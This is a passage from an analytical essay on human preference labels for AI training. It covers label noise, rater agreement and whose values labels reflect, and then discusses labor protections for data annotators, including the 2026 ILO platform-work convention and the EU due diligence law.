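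Labeling errors that consistently favor one type of response affect training differently from random errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels to favor shorter responses. Once the flip rate reached 20 percent, a training method designed to tolerate wrong labels did worse than the ordinary method. Real data also contains such biases. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) found labels in Anthropic's original human data that seemed to reward length or flattery, although two of the four people who rechecked the labels were the paper's own researchers.

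Many researchers still flip a fixed share of labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, flips 20 and 40 percent of them to compare correction methods. None of these experiments compared models trained on labels from well-treated workers with models trained on labels from badly treated workers. They show how much damage a given set of errors could do, but not whether poor working conditions cause those errors.

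### How often raters agree

A developer needs the flip rate to apply the formula, and usually infers it from agreement between raters. Ouyang and colleagues reported agreement for OpenAI's training labelers and for a separate group whose labels they did not use in training. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 comparisons, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days.

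| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training labelers, with one another | 72.6% |
| OpenAI's held-out labelers, with one another | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's researchers with its crowdworkers, 2022 | 63% |
| Wu's 50 participants, with the labels in Anthropic's data | 56.1% |
| Raters in *TaP*, with one another | Nearly 80% |
| Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, with their own earlier choices | 68% |

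If two labelers make independent mistakes at the same flip rate *e*, they agree with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Agreement of 72.6 percent would therefore imply a flip rate of about 16 percent. But agreement would be the same if nobody made a mistake and people's real preferences split 84 to 16 on every pair. The flip rate could also be much higher if the labelers used the same bad shortcut.

The repeated comparisons suggest that many preferences are weak. People who had called one response much better chose the same response again 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 58.6 percent for those who had called it slightly better. They were judging how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a person, and preferences about this may be less stable than judgments on questions of fact.

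Asking workers to explain their choices may not reveal mistakes. Wu showed participants the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked why. They did not object in 91 percent of 200 trials. Some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

Published agreement rates can also depend on which data the researchers discarded. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for a dataset of 40,000 comparisons made for the chipmaker Nvidia, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers collected three to five ratings per comparison and kept the three closest together. If those still differed by more than two points, they dropped the comparison. Four raters might slightly prefer a fluent response, while a fifth looks up its main claim, finds it false and strongly prefers the other response.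 This procedure would discard the fifth rating and record excellent agreement.

### When disagreement is not error

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* tested whether experts agree more than crowdworkers, particularly when safety is at stake, by having three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practiced with the rating scales for 90 minutes, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the severity of possible harm.

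The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Responses about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed, while raters disagreed least about those on attention deficit disorder.

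The disagreement was largely systematic. In 163 of the 170 cases where the first psychiatrist gave a response a 4 for making the chatbot's limits clear, the third gave it a 2. The third psychiatrist explained in an interview that a response earned a high rating only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested getting professional help. Averaging the 4 and the 2 gives a 3, which reflects neither standard. Three psychiatrists can't represent their profession, but their ratings show that careful experts can disagree for reasons that more training in the task wouldn't remove.

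Whether a dissenting label is an error depends on what the developer wants the labels for. The three roles that Coyne describes for annotators (extension, evidence and authority) suit different questions, so the same worker may need to do several jobs:

| Question | Purpose of the labels | What the developer should do with a dissenting label |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension of the company's judgment | Compare it with what the company wants |
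| Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | Check it against medical knowledge |
| Is it offensive to repeat these song lyrics? | Evidence about a community's standards | Count it, as in an opinion poll |
| Should the chatbot take a side in a political dispute? | Authority of the public | Give it a vote |

A flip rate makes sense for the dosage question because it has a right answer, but not for the political question, where a developer who removed dissenting raters would be excluding political opinions rather than correcting errors. The psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers is partly about policy, which a company could settle in its instructions. Whether a response endangers a suicidal person is closer to a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer.

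Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were training it to match their own preferences. Their screening test also favored labelers who agreed with them. Coyne treats Anthropic's 2022 project mainly as a case of evidence because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement. OpenAI's higher agreement rate therefore does little to show that its labels were more accurate.

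### Whose preferences the labels record

A model can learn the wrong preferences even if no rater makes a mistake. Suppose a chatbot has two groups of users of equal size, and 80 percent of the first group but only 30 percent of the second prefer blunt answers to tactful ones. Overall, 55 percent of users prefer blunt answers. If nine-tenths of the raters come from the second group, only 35 percent of the labels will favor blunt answers. The reward model will learn the opposite of what most users want, and more labels from the same raters won't correct this.

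The published evidence is mixed on whether workers in a few low-wage countries decide how chatbots behave. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project, reported that its labelers were more likely to be white and American. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeat a claim that Filipinos and Bangladeshis make up half of OpenAI's annotators. In the very small InstructGPT survey, they made up 44 percent of respondents.

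Nvidia's dataset gives a fuller picture, because Wang and colleagues published the locations of more than 6,400 annotators:

| Location | Annotators on general tasks | Annotators on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.3% | 25.3% |
| United Kingdom | 16.9% | 3.4% |
| Canada | 10.8% | 6.8% |
| Philippines | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| India | 2.8% | 19.9% |
| Egypt | Under 0.05% | 15.4% |
| Kenya | None | None |

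In this dataset, people in poorer countries had much more influence over judgments about code than about tone or opinion. Wang and colleagues removed unsafe material before the annotators saw it, so this finding may not apply to safety labeling, for which Kenya is better known.

Raters' own values also matter less when the buyer's instructions are detailed. A worker in Nairobi who applies an American company's rules is mostly recording the company's values. Her own views matter where the rules are vague, as Coyne thinks they often are. Even then, if she could lose her account for failing gold questions, she has good reason to guess what the buyer wants. Moving annotation work to Kenya may therefore give Kenyans very little say over the models.

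Some researchers choose raters for their cultural knowledge. For *CARE* (2025), researchers paid native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese $18 an hour to help make models more aware of their cultures. Most were international students, whose views may differ from those of people who stayed in their home countries. Lodoen and Orchard note that users can't see who trained a chatbot, so they may mistake one group's way of writing for neutral, standard language.

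### What still depends on human judgment

Developers have replaced many human labels in three ways. In AI feedback, a model compares responses in place of a person. In constitutional AI, the model judges them by principles that people wrote. For mathematics and much of programming, developers can reward the model being trained when software confirms that its answer is right, without using preferences.

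According to Coyne, early studies found that training on AI feedback worked as well as training on human feedback, or better. In *TaP*, AI raters agreed with people up to 90 percent of the time and with one another more than 90 percent of the time. But different models may agree because they make the same mistakes. Wu found that the typical AI judge changed its choice 91 percent of the time when told that the response it had rejected was much better and asked to reconsider. Many of the models Wu tested are now old, and a developer could avoid the problem by not challenging the judge's choices.

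Using written principles shifts influence from many raters to the few people who write the principles. Coyne notes that a company can share some of this influence by letting a representative group of outsiders choose the principles. Either way, annotators in Manila or Nairobi are unlikely to be the people who decide what the model should value.

Human feedback remains most useful where no program can check the answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of whether a story is engaging, and note that AI companies with the strongest models were still hiring specialists in 2025. Mercor's growth and Anthropic's continued use of paid workers show that demand for human workers persisted in 2026.

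As software takes over routine comparisons, it leaves people with more of the difficult ones. Hurried labelers are most likely to make the same mistake on these, so working conditions may remain just as important for the model even with fewer human labelers.

Developers also use human labels to check finished models. If a new model is better than the old one in 60 percent of comparisons, raters who choose the worse answer 20 percent of the time will prefer the new model in only 56 percent. The developer then needs almost three times as many comparisons to be equally sure that the new model is better.

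Shared mistakes can also lead a developer to choose the less accurate of two AI judges. Suppose human labels are wrong on 20 percent of test pairs. One judge is right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the human ones, so it matches the human labels 77 percent of the time. A second judge is right 85 percent of the time, but all its errors are fluent wrong answers that the human labelers also chose, so it matches their labels 95 percent of the time. A developer who trusted the human labels would pick the second judge, and could then use it on millions of comparisons that no person will read.

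## Rules that could hold in every host country

Countries gain by undercutting one another's labor standards only if buyers save money by moving, so a remedy has to reduce or outweigh that saving. It can reward countries that keep strict rules, commit many host countries to the same rules, or bind buyers in every country they buy from. Work can still move to a country that hasn't joined, or to a buyer the rule doesn't cover.

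### Two programs from the clothing industry

Until the end of 2004, the United States capped clothing imports from many countries. Under its 1999 agreement with Cambodia, it could raise Cambodia's caps by up to 14 percent a year, and later 18 percent, if the country's factories substantially complied with labor law. ILO monitors inspected the factories and published the names of those that failed to fix problems. The whole industry could lose the increase because of a few bad factories, so the Cambodian government refused export licenses to firms that kept the monitors out. Employment in the industry grew from about 80,000 in 1998 to about 270,000 in 2004.

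A bonus of this size can keep a government from undercutting a strict rival. In the two-country game, when half the jobs would move, undercutting raises the government's total from 8,000 to 9,000. If staying strict brought in 14 percent more jobs, its total would be 9,120, slightly more than it would get by undercutting. But the bonus would be far too small if the rival were already lax, because the strict country would get 4,560, compared with 6,000 if it went lax too.

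The bonus disappeared when the import caps ended in January 2005. Cambodia kept the inspections compulsory, and employment continued to grow until the 2008 recession. New American limits on Chinese clothing helped during those years. The ILO program stopped naming individual factories in 2006 and resumed in 2014. In between, factories kept most of their earlier improvements but made new ones more slowly.

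Data labels face no import caps or tariffs that a government could relax in return for inspections. Silva suggests that governments use their own purchasing as leverage instead. A ministry buying an AI system could require the seller to disclose who labeled its data and under what conditions, though this would influence only companies that want government contracts.

The 2013 Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh bound the clothing brands that bought from the country's factories. Brands and two global union federations signed it after the Rana Plaza collapse, and more than 200 companies eventually joined. It covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. Engineers inspected the buildings and published their findings. Brands had to make sure factories could afford repairs, and had to stop buying from any that refused to make them. The unions could take a brand to arbitration,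 and one brand settled a case for $2.3 million in 2018.

By then, factories had fixed roughly 85 percent of the hazards that the first inspections found. The industry survived the stricter rules, and Bangladesh's clothing exports rose from about $21.5 billion in the 2013 financial year to $30.6 billion in 2018. Some companies moved orders to other countries, so exports might have grown faster without the rules.

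The original accord expired in 2018, and a successor agreement continued to bind the brands. In 2020 a Bangladeshi council of manufacturers, brands and unions took over the inspections, and a new international accord followed in 2021. The pressure on brands never fully ended, so we can't tell from this case whether factories would have stayed safe without it.

The 2013 accord applied only in Bangladesh, so a brand could avoid its costs by ordering from Vietnam. An accord for data work would need to cover a buyer's vendors in every country. If half the jobs would normally move to a country with lax rules, and buyers of more than half the work agreed to the same standards everywhere, fewer than a quarter of the jobs would move. Strict rules would then be each government's best choice. A few AI companies buy much of the work, which should make an agreement easier to reach than one among hundreds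 of clothing brands, but they haven't signed one so far.

### The 2026 treaty on platform work

On June 12, 2026, the ILO adopted its first treaty on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Only two governments, the United States and New Zealand, voted against it, according to Jeffrey Vogt of the Solidarity Center, an American labor rights group.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) binds only countries that ratify it, and comes into force a year after the second ratification. No country appears to have ratified it by early December 2026, and even if two had, it could not come into force before June 2027. *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention* (Ecaldre, 2026) reported a campaign for ratification in the Philippines a week after the vote to adopt the convention. BWI's *Mauritius* reports that unions there met their labor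 minister in September to ask for ratification. Paulón and Farías' *Ley aprobatoria del Convenio N°193 sobre el trabajo decente*, a bill proposed by two members of Argentina's Congress, would approve the convention.

The convention covers online platforms and protects workers whether or not they are employees, so it would apply to freelancers on a site like Remotasks. It is less clear whether it covers people who label data in a vendor's office. The convention also covers intermediaries that supply workers to a platform. If a buyer assigns and monitors tasks through its own software, as Meta did at Sama, a lawyer might argue that the buyer is the platform and the vendor is the intermediary, though no court has considered this argument.

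The treaty addresses many of the problems that data workers report, but with large gaps:

| Problem | What a ratifying country must do | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid tasks | Ensure that platforms pay what they owe, in full and on time | A contract may provide that the platform owes nothing for rejected work |
| Very low pay | Guarantee employees the minimum wage | It need only consider doing the same for the self-employed |
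| Closed accounts | Give workers an explanation and a review of automated decisions, and ban closures on unlawful grounds | The review applies only "as appropriate" |
| Disturbing material | Let workers leave a situation that they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger to their health | Harm that builds up over months may not seem imminent |
| Contracts under foreign law | "Preferably" apply the law of the country where the work is done | National law or other agreements may provide otherwise |

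Experts disagree about how much these gaps matter. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that the rule on foreign law must be read together with workers' right to an accessible remedy. On this reading, a platform couldn't make a Filipino labeler sue in a distant court over a small sum. Asian Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* calls the same rule a loss for workers because the word "preferably" lets contracts override local protections. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and an adviser to an Indian union federation wrote the critical review, so both wanted a strong treaty.

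National courts and legislatures will have to settle many of these questions without detailed guidance. The ILO had planned to adopt a recommendation on how to apply the treaty, but negotiators ran out of time. Asian Labour Review expects the recommendation to take another two or three years.

Ratification would be harder to reverse than an ordinary promise, because a country can't withdraw until the convention has been in force for ten years, and withdrawal then takes another year. That should reassure rival countries that fear being undercut. But a government can ratify a treaty and fail to apply it, as the long-running complaint against Bangladesh alleges. It can also exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers from the convention where special problems arise, if it consults employers and unions and reports its reasons to the ILO.

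A platform could still close its accounts in Kenya and recruit in a country that hasn't ratified the treaty. Competing host countries would therefore gain more by ratifying together than one at a time. The treaty's demands are modest, which limits a platform's incentive to leave. Explaining why an account was closed costs much less than paying every freelancer a minimum wage. But because its demands are modest, the treaty would also do little to stop competition over pay.

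### What remains of the EU's supply-chain law

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive applies to the buyer, whichever host country it uses. It requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their own operations and among their suppliers, and to prevent, reduce or end them. The EU adopted it in 2024, delayed it in April 2025 and weakened it in February 2026. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) sets out the changes:

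| | 2024 version | After the 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| Other companies covered | Over €450 million in EU turnover | Over €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU-wide rules on civil liability | Yes | No, each member state decides |
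| Duty to end a supplier relationship as a last resort | Yes | No |

Companies don't have to comply with the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) until July 2029. SOMO's *Updated Datahub shows 1,400 corporate groups covered by weakened CSDDD* counts 1,447 corporate groups that the law will still cover, 182 of them American.

The law probably covers the largest buyers of data work. Silva expects it to cover Big Tech, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all sell far more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU. It is harder to tell whether the law covers younger AI developers, because most companies don't publish their EU revenue. Most vendors are probably too small to be covered. Even Mercor, at its pace in the first half of 2026, would take in only about $1.2 billion a year worldwide.

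A buyer covered by the law may still give data workers little attention. It starts with information that is "already reasonably available" and investigates only the areas where abuses seem most likely and severe. Amazon, for example, might look first at its warehouses and the factories that make its devices. Where risks are equally serious, a company may give priority to its direct suppliers, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, which could leave out workers several subcontractors away.

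The revised law also bars companies from asking a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees for information, except as a last resort. A platform with 10,000 freelancers could have just a few hundred employees, so a buyer might treat it as one of these smaller suppliers.

One of the cuts may have helped workers. Under the 2024 version, a buyer that couldn't get a vendor to stop abuses might eventually have had to end the contract, leaving the vendor's workers without jobs. The revised law lets the buyer keep the contract and continue pressing for improvements, although it also makes it easier for the buyer to do very little.

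The law's main advantage is that a buyer can't avoid it by moving a project from Nairobi to Manila. Work could still shift to AI companies with few sales in Europe. But those companies would first have to win business from the largest developers, which is much harder than opening accounts in another country.

### Making the client answer for a vendor's workers

A company can often satisfy a due diligence law by showing that it took reasonable steps. Under joint liability, the company owes its vendor's workers their wages if the vendor doesn't pay, even if the company took those steps.

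Suppose a vendor goes bankrupt owing 1,000 workers $400 each, with only $100,000 left to pay them. If only the vendor is liable, each worker gets $100. With joint liability, the client must pay the other $300,000. A client that knows this has good reason to check the vendor's finances, or to hold back part of its payment until the workers have been paid. It also gains nothing by choosing a vendor too poor to pay claims.

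California already makes companies share responsibility for the wages of workers supplied by labor contractors. But the law covers only work at the company's premises or worksite, so it wouldn't help someone labeling data in Nairobi. The ILO convention requires countries to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries, but doesn't specify how. A country could place nearly all the responsibility on the vendor, as Kenya's outsourcing bill would.

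The effect on competition depends on which country makes the client liable. If only Kenya did so, a client could avoid the risk by moving its work to Ghana. That move would make no difference to an American AI company if the United States made all such companies liable. The EU-wide rules on civil liability would have come closer to imposing liability in the client's home country than anything now in force, although companies could have defended themselves by showing that they had taken care.

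Liability rules can also make the labels worse. In many legal systems, a client that supervises the work closely is more likely to count as an employer, so a cautious client might stop answering annotators' questions and communicate only through the vendor's managers. In the IBM project, annotators who could talk directly to the researchers responded better to feedback. A law that made clients liable for unpaid wages regardless of how closely they supervised would remove this reason to avoid direct contact.

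### Ratings, pay floors and unions

Buyers could adopt common standards without waiting for a law, for example by buying only from vendors with a minimum Fairwork rating. Few vendors would qualify at present. Fairwork has assessed four of the 30 intermediaries that Silva identified, and all four scored below 5 out of 10. Only two guaranteed the minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and one protected workers' freedom to organize. An immediate minimum of 7 would exclude all four, so a threshold that rose each year would be more realistic.

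Large cloud companies could apply such a threshold through systems they already have. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends data-work vendors that Amazon has screened for cybersecurity and confidentiality agreements. Silva found no sign that the screening covers working conditions. Amazon could add working conditions fairly easily, though it would need reliable evidence from the vendors.

Appen told Silva that it now pays all contributors at least the equivalent of their local minimum wage, and Scale AI said its safeguards keep earnings at or above that level. These promises could help many freelancers, particularly if the companies count unpaid waiting time, but governments would still have an incentive to hold their minimum wages down. If the minimum wage is $1.00 an hour in one country and $0.80 in another, a buyer can save 20 percent by moving the work, and the first country can win it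 back by cutting its minimum.

A pay floor based on independent estimates of living costs would work better than one tied to the legal minimum wage, because a government couldn't lower it by changing the law. Buyers could still save money by sending work to countries with lower living costs, but not by choosing countries with weaker wage laws.

A voluntary floor also lasts only as long as the buyer supports it. In 2023, American workers who rated Google's AI through Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google ended the contract about a year later and moved the work to other suppliers. Google said its aim was efficiency, and the timing doesn't prove that the raise was the reason. But the workers had no agreement requiring the new suppliers to pay the higher rate. An accord among buyers could include that requirement.

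Workers have started to organize across borders so that a company faces similar demands wherever it goes. Du and Okolo describe the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, which campaigns for fair pay and safe conditions in several countries, and Turkopticon, through which Mechanical Turk workers support one another. Joan Kinyua told the AI Now Institute that a visit from a German workers' council inspired Kenyans to found the Data Labelers Association. The association now belongs to an alliance with members in the Philippines and the United States.

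These groups can compare pay rates and warn one another about vendors. When a project moves from Nairobi to Accra, Kenyan workers can tell Ghanaians what to ask for before signing. Kinyua says that publicly naming AI companies works because they dislike bad publicity for their products. But companies can retaliate. Du and Okolo report that moderators in Turkey accused a TikTok contractor of firing them for trying to form a union. Data workers also lack a contract they can enforce against the buyers, which gave the unions in Bangladesh much of their power.

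### The danger to jobs

The main objection to common standards is that every poor country could lose work at once if higher costs led buyers to order fewer labels, hire more people in rich countries or switch to software. Governments in host countries may also suspect that unions in rich countries want high standards partly to keep jobs at home.

This objection is strong against a single world wage, because an AI company that had to pay $15 an hour everywhere would have much less reason to hire in Nairobi. It has little force against a rule that platforms must pay what they owe, which costs honest platforms almost nothing. The ILO convention consists mostly of cheap rules like this one. Its broad support among governments suggests that most host countries don't regard it as a plot by rich countries, although voting for a treaty commits a government to less than ratifying it does.

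Higher labor standards would probably do little to speed up automation, because AI-generated labels are already so much cheaper than human ones. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference example costs $1.30 and an AI-generated one costs two cents, which makes the human example 65 times as expensive. If new standards raised its price by 20 percent, to $1.56, it would be 78 times as expensive. The extra 26 cents won't make buyers switch if they need a person's judgment, and buyers who find the AI-generated label good enough will probably switch at either price.

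But some work lies between these extremes. A developer might use people for 10,000 examples at $1.30 but only 8,000 at $1.56, and use software for the other 2,000. Higher labor costs also give developers more reason to improve the software. These effects should be largest for routine labeling, which employs many of the poorest workers, so some of them could lose their jobs even if the standards are modest.

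On platforms with a great deal of power over wages, a moderate pay floor would probably reduce profits before it reduced jobs. In the clothing industry, employment in Cambodia and exports from Bangladesh both grew under stricter inspection, which is somewhat reassuring. But these cases are imperfect evidence, because Cambodia received extra access to the American market and neither country had to compete with software that could do the same work for a sixtieth of the price.

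Governments could reduce the risk of losing contracts by starting with protections that cost little, such as on-time payment and a fair review before an account is closed. They could then raise minimum pay gradually and check whether new projects still arrive. Buyers could also agree to commit to a minimum volume of work, so that a country would not lose its contracts as soon as it improved its rules.

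### Rules that would also improve the labels

Some protections should give developers better labels, which makes buyers more likely to accept them. Others are worth having only because they protect people:

| Rule | Likely effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Pay for acceptable work, with an appeal against rejection | Better, because careful work reliably earns money |
| Pay for time spent reading instructions and training | Better, where workers now skip them to save time |
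| Limits on quotas that leave no time to check answers | Better on tasks where a capable worker needs more time |
| A way to ask the buyer questions | Better, especially on complicated tasks |
| Breaks and counseling after disturbing material | Possibly better, but nobody has measured the effect on preference labels |
| A higher pay floor | Little change in effort, but skilled workers may stay longer |
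| Severance pay and social insurance | Little direct effect |
| The right to organize | Depends on what workers bargain for |

A law that required platforms to pay for everything, including random clicks, could make labels worse. In the proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues, workers found fewer typos when almost any answer guaranteed their pay. A better rule would let clients reject bad work if they give a reason, and let workers appeal the rejection to someone other than the client.

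The ILO convention's right to a review covers automated decisions that withhold money a worker is owed. But a worker may have no right to a review if a person at the client company rejects a task and the contract requires payment only for approved work. A ratifying country could close this gap in its own law, at little cost to clients who already judge work fairly.
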